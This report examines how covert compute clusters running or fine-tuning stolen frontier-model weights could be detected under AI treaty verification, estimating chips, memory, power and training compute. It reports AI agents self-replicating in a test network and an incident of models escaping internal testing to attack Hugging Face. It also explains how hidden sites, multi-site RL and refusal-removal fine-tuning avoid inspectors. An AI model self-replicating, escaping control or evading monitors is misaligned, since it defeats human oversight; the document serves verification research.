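# Detecting hidden computer clusters that run or fine-tune unauthorized AI models

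## What is a covert AI cluster, and why look for one?

A covert AI cluster is a group of AI chips whose existence or use someone hides from those entitled to know about it. The chips may be in a building that no authority knows about, or in a well-known data center whose operator has not disclosed what they are doing. Most writing on how to find such clusters comes from researchers who study how governments could check compliance with an agreement on AI, as inspectors do for nuclear treaties. No such AI agreement is in force, so for now the search would fall to intelligence services, police and the companies whose models are stolen.

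Here we consider a cluster that runs a stolen model. A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and because they are only data, anyone with a copy and suitable software can run the model without its developer's help. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

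Developers train a model in stages. The first, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small amount of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Someone who steals a trained model skips pre-training, the stage that requires an enormous facility. The thief only has to run the model, which is called inference, and do any post-training they want. Both can run on far fewer chips.

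A developer that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same loss of control for open-weight models, which anyone can download: nobody can recall the weights, users can remove safeguards more easily, and the models can run where no one is monitoring. All of this also applies to stolen weights, and a stolen model is likely to be one that its developer thought too capable or too valuable to publish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research as things a hidden deployment might be used for.

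### Chips, operations and kilowatts

Researchers in this field often use two units, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A faster chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent.

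Chips turn electricity into heat, and both can reveal a site, so it is useful to estimate how much power a given number of chips draws. NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The board that carries the eight chips typically draws 5.6 kilowatts of that, or 700 watts a chip, according to NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*. The rest powers ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. The server's maximum works out to nearly 1.3 kilowatts a chip, which most authors round down to 1. At that rounded figure, 100 chips draw about 100 kilowatts, 1,000 chips about 1 megawatt and 10,000 chips about 10 megawatts. Cooling and other building equipment use additional power.

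Newer chips do more work per watt, which makes a cluster of a given capacity easier to hide. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents built from these chips draws less than a megawatt. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into more efficient AI chips, partly because such chips would make a data center easier to conceal.

### Who might run one, and where

States, companies, and criminal groups could all run covert clusters. States are the best equipped because they have territory, money, and the power to turn inspectors away. A company could hide a cluster behind a legitimate computing business. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

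The fourth candidate is an AI system that has copied itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to install a complete working model on other machines in a test network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, while Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, managed 6%. The target machines were deliberately easy to hack, and because the agents were following instructions, the test measured their ability to copy a model but not their inclination to do so. Still, a search for stolen weights cannot assume that the thief is a human who rents a building and accepts deliveries.

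Where the chips sit matters more to the searcher than who runs them, and there are three situations.

One kind of covert cluster is the undeclared site, a facility that no one has reported to any authority. Searchers have to find it before they can learn anything about what it does. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such facilities "dark compute".

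Another is the unauthorized model inside a declared data center, one that its operator has reported to an authority and opened to some form of monitoring. The address is public, and the chips may be on a register. Most of the chips do permitted work, and the stolen model runs alongside that work. Baker and colleagues separate this case from the hidden site, listing two things a verifier must establish: that the use of known data centers is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden ones. The two cases also call for different tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that records a digest of all traffic between a data center and the outside world, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The paper explicitly excludes the search for undeclared hardware.

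A covert cluster may also run on rented cloud capacity. The chips belong to a provider, the site may be legitimate, and the provider may not know what its customer is running. The natural safeguard is for providers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, but this has had little attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification. Two of the eight include identity checks by computing providers. One, the draft by Scher and colleagues, includes limits on cloud access for countries outside the agreement, but only as a reserve measure. Under that draft's basic terms, an outsider could still rent chips in a member country, where monitors would check that no banned training took place. Those monitors would have little reason to object to a customer who only ran inference on a stolen model.

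### Why most proposals target large training runs

Verification researchers have mostly designed methods to detect the giant training runs that produce new frontier models, rather than hidden clusters that run or fine-tune existing ones. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Covering smaller activity would mean intruding on modest computing clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also require more precise measurement, since verification tends to rely on random samples and approximate measurements, and a small violation can be lost in statistical noise. They see some merit in the limit because it restrains government overreach, but they concede that a frontier model might do serious harm even when run on a small scale.

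Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, also focus on training, but for a different reason. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so they aim to prevent the creation of new models. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Once a dangerous model exists, they write, governance must cover inference as well as training. They want a halt before then because controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

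Stealing a frontier model's weights gets around limits on training compute. These limits work because training a strong model normally takes a great deal of computation, which requires a large number of chips. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without doing any of that computation.

The focus on training also rested on a judgment by Scher and colleagues that the models existing in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to do much to advance superintelligence. That judgment is now more than a year old. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. More of what a model can do therefore depends on stages that a thief can carry out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026)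 still focuses on training. It examines whether anyone could build undersea facilities large enough to train frontier models, which is a far larger undertaking than running one.

### The limits in one draft treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is still the most useful yardstick because it gives exact numbers and sets lower limits than other proposals. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Other training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, while smaller runs are unrestricted.

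A separate hardware rule requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, to be registered and housed in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two servers, so three such servers in one building would exceed the limit.

The hardware rule backs up the training rule by making illegal training slow. If chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The same assumptions give the following times for other cluster sizes.

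| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kW | 5 months | 4 years |
| 16 | 20 kW | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 hours | 28 hours |

Two years on 16 chips is a serious obstacle for someone training a model from scratch. The hardware rule does much less to support the post-training ban. A cluster small enough to avoid registration could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, which would be illegal, but no monitor would be present to notice. Inference has no FLOP limit because, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had already published the weights of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody could stop people from using them, though it might be feasible to stop large modifications.

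The other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison are less strict. Three of them also cap training compute, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. Two of those three regulate hardware by speed, starting at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. A few dozen chips running a stolen model would fall below both hardware thresholds.

Scher and colleagues set the hardware limit at 16 rather than lower, partly to spare hobbyists and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They expect even this limit to be difficult to enforce. They also cite a precedent for basing a rule on what verifiers can detect. The 1963 test ban treaty exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to spot.

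### Three tasks for whoever is looking

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control. They derive three tasks from it.

The first task is to stop uncontrolled acquisition by ensuring that every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored facility. The second is to find hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that no one has declared. The third is to prevent misuse of monitored chips, called "escape from the control regime". If no new chips could be diverted, the hidden stock could not grow, so the search for hidden chips would be needed only once, when the agreement began.

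Preventing misuse differs from finding hidden capacity because it involves chips that are already known. An inspector can visit them, attach instruments, demand records or, as a last resort, have the power cut. None of this is possible with a hidden cluster, and smaller clusters leave weaker clues to their location. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first of the three tasks to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They found that existing proposals focus more on preventing misuse than on the other two tasks.

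They are fairly confident about monitored chips. They argue that because each chip is watched individually, a lower threshold does not by itself weaken the regime, and a complete shutdown remains possible if doubts persist. That reasoning fits a ban on large training runs better than it fits stolen weights. A declared data center may be full of chips lawfully running inference. If a few of them run a stolen model, they do the same kind of work as the rest, so an inspector must identify the model as well as the type of computation. Shutting down the whole site would stop the stolen model but also every lawful service there, and the inspector would first need a reason to suspect that site.

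## How much hardware does it take to run a stolen frontier model?

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights sit in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. The smallest cluster that can run a stolen model is therefore the smallest one with enough of that memory. Weights are also called parameters, and the total works out as follows:

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + (conversations × tokens in each × bytes per token)

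The first product is the model itself, and the second is its working memory, called the KV cache. The chips use this cache to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that they do not have to compute them again. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word.

The leading AI companies do not disclose the sizes of their models, so this estimate uses an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 1 trillion parameters, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* reports test scores close to those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two leading closed models of early 2026. At 8 bits (1 byte) per parameter, the model would take up 1 terabyte. Moonshot ships it in a 4-bit format, which halves that to about 500 gigabytes. Some parts of the model are stored at higher precision, so 560 gigabytes is a safer guess.

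A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. The 4-bit model just fits, leaving little memory for conversations, and the 8-bit version needs two such servers. A server with eight H200s, which are H100s with more memory, has about 1,130 gigabytes. A server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes, and one with eight B300s has 2,304, so either can run the 8-bit version alone.

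The best closed models are probably larger than K2.6. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) use Moonshot's later Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a proxy for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, which they place in the same size range. K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes at roughly 4 bits per parameter, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero* by Umans, a small company that hosts the model. That is slightly too much for one B200 server, so K3 needs two B200 servers or one B300 server. K3's size also exceeds the 1,280 gigabytes that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in an unregistered cluster, while the 4-bit K2.6 is well below that limit.

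Longer conversations need more working memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that a B300 server kept about 43 million tokens in chip memory and a B200 server 22 million. The B300 server has 768 gigabytes more memory, which implies that each token takes about 37 kilobytes. The median request in these runs contained 88,000 tokens, so it took up about 3 gigabytes. Hundreds of simultaneous agents can need as much memory as the model itself.

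### Why one user is slow and a thousand are cheap

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read all the weights involved from memory. With one user, the chips spend most of their time waiting for those weights. Operators can reduce this waiting by batching requests, so that the chips read the weights once and use them to generate the next token in many conversations.

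*Inference economics of language models* (2025) works out the best batch size for a simple case, a model on one chip with short conversations. Suppose the model has N parameters of p bytes each, and the chip reads B bytes and performs C FLOP per second. Reading the weights takes N × p / B seconds, however many conversations share them. The arithmetic takes 2 × N × b / C seconds for a batch of b conversations, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. The two times are equal when

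b = p × C / (2 × B)

An H200 performs 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the same as an H100, and reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second from memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, the best batch size is about 206 simultaneous conversations. A thief who runs only one uses about half a percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Beyond 206, adding conversations slows all of them down without increasing the chip's total output.

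Almost all frontier models are now sparse, which affects how much hardware they need. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. K2.6 has 384 experts in each sparse layer and uses 8 per token, plus one that is always on, so only 32 billion of its trillion parameters are active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the server reads 16 gigabytes of weights per token instead of 500. An H200 server, which reads 38.4 terabytes per second, could in theory generate 2,400 tokens per second for one user, compared with 77 if the model used all its weights for every token.

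Real speeds are much lower. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the memory of a B200 server would allow GLM-5, another sparse model, to generate about 3,000 tokens per second at 4 bits. The fastest measured run on such a server reached 494, at 8 bits and with specialized software that handled only one request at a time. Delays in starting and coordinating thousands of small computations account for much of the difference.

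Sparsity reduces the weight reads and arithmetic needed for each token, but it saves no memory, because any token may be routed to any expert. Each expert in K2.6 handles on average one token in 48, so keeping all of them busy takes a batch about 48 times as large as a dense model would need, or some 10,000 conversations by the simple formula. Few covert operators would have that many, so a small cluster will produce much less per chip and per kilowatt than a commercial service running the same model.

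### What a server, a rack and 1,000 chips can do

SemiAnalysis regularly measures how fast different chips run open-weight models. The table uses its 2026 results for K2.6 at about 50 tokens per second per user, which is faster than anyone reads. *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* gives the figures for B300 servers, and *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X* gives those for the GB300, a B300 sold in racks of 72 closely linked chips. The test requests contain 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, and SemiAnalysis counts both, so its totals are divided by nine in the table to count only output. The power estimates are implied by SemiAnalysis' figures for output per megawatt. Including supporting equipment, they are 1.4 kilowatts for each H200, 1.9 for each B300 and 2.1 for each GB300.

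| Hardware | Power | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 8 H200s | 11 kW | 730 | 16 |
| One server, 8 B300s | 15 kW | 3,100 | 60 |
| One rack, 72 GB300s | 150 kW | 105,000 | 2,150 |
| 1,000 B300s in separate servers | 1.9 MW | 390,000 | 7,800 |
| 1,000 GB300s in 14 racks | 2.1 MW | 1.5 million | 30,000 |

The rack has nine times as many chips as the B300 server and handles about 35 times as many conversations. Its fast internal links let the operator spread the experts over all 72 chips and batch all users' requests together. It is also compact. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes such a rack as a little over 2 meters tall, with a footprint of about half a square meter. Racks in non-AI data centers commonly use 10 kilowatts, about as much as the single H200 server in the table.

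In the conversations in the table, the model writes continuously. Agents often pause while a program runs or a web page loads, so one server can keep more of them going than the table suggests. In the DeepSeek test, a B300 server held 384 coding sessions at once, though that figure doesn't show how fast each one ran.

Renting an eight-chip B300 server in the cloud costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month, at the retail price of $3 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis lists.

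### What a thief would want the model for

The size of a covert cluster depends on its purpose. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee discusses seven possible motives and is skeptical about several of them. Banerjee reports writing the post in little more than an hour, but it covers the main cases.

Selling public access to a stolen model would take more hardware than any other use, and Banerjee thinks it would be unprofitable. A thief would lack the developer's chips and economies of scale, and could not match its prices. If the stolen model were unreleased and better than anything on sale, the developer could release it and undercut the thief. The developer could also test the rival service to see whether it was running the stolen model. A covert service would have to advertise, and with 10 million customers, 1% of them active at any moment, it would need about 46 GB300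 racks and 7 megawatts by the table's figures.

Misuse takes much less hardware. The thief Banerjee describes fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards and then uses it for surveillance or weapons development. A small group that wants help with hacking might run a few dozen agents, and one server is enough for that. Mass surveillance could take many racks, because the amount of text to process grows with the number of people watched.

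A state might steal a model that its developer uses internally but has not released. Banerjee considers such a theft valuable if the model speeds up AI research, since a country that is behind could use it to catch up. According to the table, 1,000 GB300s could run about 30,000 research agents. Those agents would also need chips for their experiments, which could easily take more computing power than running the agents. A state with a serious AI program already has large data centers, and the stolen model would probably run there, on a small share of the chips.

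Two of the motives would not lead the thief to run a covert cluster. A thief could sell the weights to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, and the buyer would then run the cluster. Banerjee doubts that the weights would be worth that much if open-weight models are only months behind. An activist could publish the weights, after which anyone could run them and searching for one hidden cluster would be pointless. Banerjee also considers theft for research secrets, but expects the weights to reveal little beyond the architecture.

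The last motive is escape, since a model might copy itself out of its developer's control. This looks less remote than it did a year ago. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had carried it out after escaping internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Finding hardware to run on is harder than escaping a test. A model as large as K3 would need more than 1.5 terabytes of unmonitored chip memory, which rules out ordinary computers.

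Instead of stealing a model, a rival can train its own on the model's answers, which is called distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that developers may be able to stop direct attempts but struggle when rivals buy recorded conversations from third parties. For a released model, distillation may give a competitor much of what it wants without a break-in. It does not work on a model that outsiders cannot query, so the models most worth stealing are probably the unreleased ones, and those most likely to run them are states and criminals who want to use them quietly.

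### What the thief needs besides the weights

The software that runs a published model's weights is free. K2.6 comes with a description of its architecture and runs on three open-source programs. Umans, a small company that has no partnership with Moonshot, offered K3 on the day of its release, but only because the developers of two of those programs had added support for it that day.

A model's weights are stored as large tables of numbers. The tables' names and dimensions reveal much of the architecture, but not every rule for combining them, such as how to select experts or encode word order. A thief without the developer's code would have to work out these rules by trial and error, which could take a skilled team months or longer if the design is unusual. Banerjee expects this problem to be rare, since someone who can reach the weights has probably also taken many of the company's other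 secrets. That seems right for an intruder who spends weeks inside the company's network, but less certain for an insider who leaves with a single file.

Even a program that runs may be very slow, or wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in SGLang, one of the main open-source programs for running models, that put stored parts of conversations in the wrong place. In a test with prompts of 127,500 tokens, the system answered 2 of 128 questions correctly before the repair and all 128 after it. A speed test would not have revealed the fault. Moonshot provides a tool for checking that others have installed K2.6 correctly, which suggests mistakes are common even with full documentation.

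K3 shows how much speed depends on the software engineers write for a chip. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* reports about 70 tokens per second per chip on H200s, serving roughly one user at a time, against 11,814 on the GB300. These counts are mostly stored input, so they can't be compared with the table above. Part of the gap comes from the model's size, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes more of it to software, because nobody had yet written the low-level programs that K3 needs on H200s. Such work can improve performance quickly. SemiAnalysis recorded a hundredfold improvement for DeepSeek V4 within 26 days of its release.

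A thief who has the weights, and either has the code or can reconstruct it, can therefore run a slow copy of the model. Matching a commercial service takes specialists to optimize the software, or many more chips to make up for its inefficiency. Once a first copy is running, a stolen model that writes good code could do some of this optimization itself. SemiAnalysis finds that AI coding agents already speed up such work when the problem is familiar, but that new designs still need expert judgment.

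### The same output from less power

Newer chips can run K2.6 on much less power. SemiAnalysis measured 821 tokens per second on each H200, counting input and output, at the speeds used in the table. The GB300 rack processes about ten times as many tokens per second for each kilowatt. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives the same ratio for K2.6 and a ratio of up to 25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. H200s would need about 1.5 megawatts to handle the 2,150 conversations that one GB300 rack handles on 150 kilowatts.

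The next generation, Vera Rubin, continues the trend. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, analyze early tests by the cloud company CoreWeave on DeepSeek R1, an older model. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many near 200. If the lower ratio held for K2.6, the same 2,150 conversations would need about 75 kilowatts. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports gains of up to 30 times on recorded agent sessions. Ibarra and colleagues had expected long sessions to favor Rubin because of its larger and faster memory, but NVIDIA's figure is a best case and little guide to the typical gain.

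Rubin can also store weights in about 3 bits each. This would shrink K3 to 1,094 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of four chips, though Ibarra and colleagues caution that the model may lose some accuracy in this format.

These gains help a large covert operation more than a small one. A group running only a few dozen agents must still hold the whole model in memory, and its single server draws 10 to 15 kilowatts with old or new chips. Models have also grown, and K3 needs almost three times as much memory as K2.6. But for an agent workforce of a fixed size, the power draw that a searcher might notice has fallen tenfold from the H200 to the GB300.

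## How much compute does it take to fine-tune or further train stolen weights?

Running a stolen model mainly takes memory. Changing it takes more memory and a lot of computation, and the amounts depend on the method and on how much the thief wants to change. A small change takes about an hour on the server that already runs the model. Trying to make the model generally more capable could take 1,000 chips more than a year.

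### Three ways to change a model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight to make the model more likely to produce output like the operator's examples. For each weight, the chips also store a correction, called a gradient, running averages of earlier corrections, and usually a second, more precise copy of the weight. The most common setup takes 16 bytes per weight in total, compared with about half a byte for running a model in a 4-bit format. A model with a trillion weights, such as K2.6, therefore needs 16 terabytes, the combined chip memory of 200 H100s or seven B300 servers. Operators can reduce this somewhat by storing the averages at lower precision or by moving them to the servers' ordinary memory, which is slower.

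Full fine-tuning also needs fast links between chips. After every batch of examples, the chips combine their corrections to the weights. For a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, they must exchange at least 2 terabytes. The networks inside an AI data center can do this in seconds, but a link of 25 gigabits per second would need more than ten minutes per batch. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect their servers, or if they work together on a job. It uses that speed because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers.

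Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a table of weights with m rows and n columns, the add-on is two thin tables, m × r and r × n, whose product is added to the original. Training therefore adjusts only r × (m + n) numbers instead of m × n. For a 7,000 by 7,000 table and an r of 16, that is 224,000 numbers instead of 49 million. Only the add-on needs gradients and averages, and the frozen weights can stay in their 4-bit format, so one H200 server has enough memory to adapt a model the size of K2.6. The amount of arithmetic falls much less, by at most about a third, because every example still has to pass through the whole model and back.

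In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each problem rather than starting from examples of the right answer. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The operator can update all the weights this way or only a low-rank add-on. Either way, the cluster needs enough memory for training and for a running copy of the model that writes the attempts, and sometimes for a second model that scores them. *DeepTrans* (2025) describes a translation model trained on 16 of Nvidia's H20 chips, 8 of which only ran the scoring model.

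### From tokens to operations

Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens

generation FLOP = 2 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes three times as much compute per token as generation because the chips must also work backward through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses the first rule and assumes that chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training, a typical figure. It assumes a lower percentage for generation, where memory is the bottleneck.

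Suppose a thief fine-tunes K2.6 on 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each and trains on each example three times, for a total of 60 million tokens. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so the job takes 6 × 32 billion × 60 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. One H200 server running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about an hour. Small jobs on sparse models often run less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed the server would finish overnight. The job uses less than one eight-thousandth of the compute allowed under the draft treaty's limit on post-training.

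A long reinforcement-learning run, by contrast, can reach the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP. For example, if the model makes 8,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each in every one of 5,000 rounds, it writes 400 billion tokens. Generating them takes 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP and training on them takes another 7.7 × 10^22, for a total just over 10^23.

Writing the attempts takes most of the time, though it accounts for only a quarter of these operations. At the 105,000 tokens per second that SemiAnalysis measured for K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB300s, 400 billion tokens take 44 days. The same rack could do the training in about 12 days at 40% of its 16-bit speed, so the whole run would take eight weeks on one rack drawing 150 kilowatts. The rack's 20 terabytes of memory are just enough for full fine-tuning. The run could take less time than this, because SemiAnalysis measured the rack while it was generating tokens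 quickly for each user, and a training run can accept slower generation for each attempt in exchange for higher total output. It could also take longer, because the chips will sit idle for part of the time if the attempts involve running programs or searching the web.

### What developers have spent

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the training costs of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, which are H100s with slower links, made for export to China. R1 itself took another 80 hours on the same chips. With data preparation included, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

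*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the R1-Zero run used 3.75% as much compute as the model's pre-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the R1-Zero run at about 10^23 FLOP. The figure is probably somewhat lower, since reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Even so, the run came close to the draft treaty's limit in eight days with about half a megawatt of chips.

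Developers have since used much more compute. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Their own longest run trained a model with only 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours on GB200s, which are more than twice as fast as H100s.

Training a specialized model can be very cheap. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a research agent that took 3 chip-hours of fine-tuning and 750 of reinforcement learning on eight A100s, the generation before the H100. This cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for a similar earlier agent. Most of the saving came from scoring each attempt in more detail, which cut the number of training rounds from 1,900 to 140. The runs in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters,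 took 60 to 72 hours on four H200s. The same training on a stolen frontier model would take several times more compute per token.

Adding a body of knowledge takes more data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes continuing a model's pre-training with a focus on Indian languages and then fine-tuning it. The released model took about 53,000 H200-hours. Nearly half went into a single phase with 974 billion tokens, and only 763 H200-hours went into reinforcement learning.

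Published totals like this one usually leave out failed runs and experiments. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the longest run used at most a quarter of the 400,000 chip-hours. A thief could skip some of the experiments by copying published recipes.

### Fewer chips, more time

A job's duration is its total FLOP divided by the cluster's speed. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so they need about six months to reach 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' more optimistic assumptions shorten this to ten weeks. A thousand H100s at 40% of peak need about three days.

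The table shows each job's chip-hours divided by the number of chips. The chips are the ones each project used, and the last two rows assume H100s at 40% utilization.

| Job | Chip-hours | On 16 chips | On 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research agent (*DEEPRUBRIC*) | 750 | 2 days | 45 minutes |
| Indian-language model (*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*) | 53,000 | 5 months | 2 days |
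| Longest run by Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 | 9 months | 4 days |
| R1, including R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 147,000 | 1 year | 6 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 500 years | 8 years |

Some of the times for 16 chips are hypothetical because the chips have too little memory. R1 has over 600 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning would need about 10 terabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1.3 terabytes. A group with so few chips would have to use low-rank adaptation or a smaller model. The times for 1,000 chips are also calculated as if every job could be divided perfectly among them, which would not happen with a job as small as the first in the table.

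A cluster of 1,000 chips draws a megawatt, but its operator could finish a forbidden training run before anyone arranged an inspection. A cluster of 16 chips is much harder to notice, but it would have to stay hidden for months to finish the run.

The last row shows roughly how much compute a thief saves by stealing a finished model. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee later clarified that this figure includes post-training. The strongest models may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable could have taken more.

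A run of 10^23 FLOP is a thousandth of 10^26, but what it can achieve grows over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP would achieve in two years what takes nearly 10^24 now. The estimate comes from pre-training, but the saving in *DEEPRUBRIC* shows that the compute needed for post-training can also fall very quickly.

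### Why reinforcement learning can span several sites

Only part of a reinforcement-learning run needs tightly linked chips. Khatri and colleagues divide their chips into generators, which write attempts at the training tasks, and trainers, which update the weights. Each copy of the model on the generators works independently, sending its finished attempts to the trainers and occasionally receiving new weights.

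In the example of the long run, each round of attempts produces 80 million tokens, which is well under a gigabyte of data. The updated weights are much larger, about 560 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, but a line of 10 gigabits per second would carry them in seven or eight minutes. The GB300 rack takes almost 13 minutes to generate one round of attempts, so even weights sent after every round would arrive in time.

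The generators can also work with slightly outdated weights. In the setup that Khatri and colleagues found most efficient, the trainers send out new weights as soon as they are ready, and the generators switch to them partway through an attempt. Letting the trainers run up to eight updates ahead before they had to wait worked best. A method that tolerates delay should also cope with slower links, although the experiment did not test distance.

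A long run can therefore be spread across several sites. The trainers must be close together, and they need several dozen of the newest chips for full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model. Each of the other sites could be as small as a single server that can hold the model, and its power use would look like ordinary inference. The draft treaty would still count these sites as one cluster because they work on the same job, but an inspector would first have to show that they work together. The regular transfers of hundreds of gigabytes from one address to all the others might help, if someone can see that traffic.

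### What further training can add

Removing a model's refusals takes less compute than most other changes. A model that refuses to explain something usually already has the knowledge in its weights, so fine-tuning only has to change when it answers. The one-hour example is a reasonable guide to the compute needed. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, however, the thief would also have to supply that material and train the model on it.

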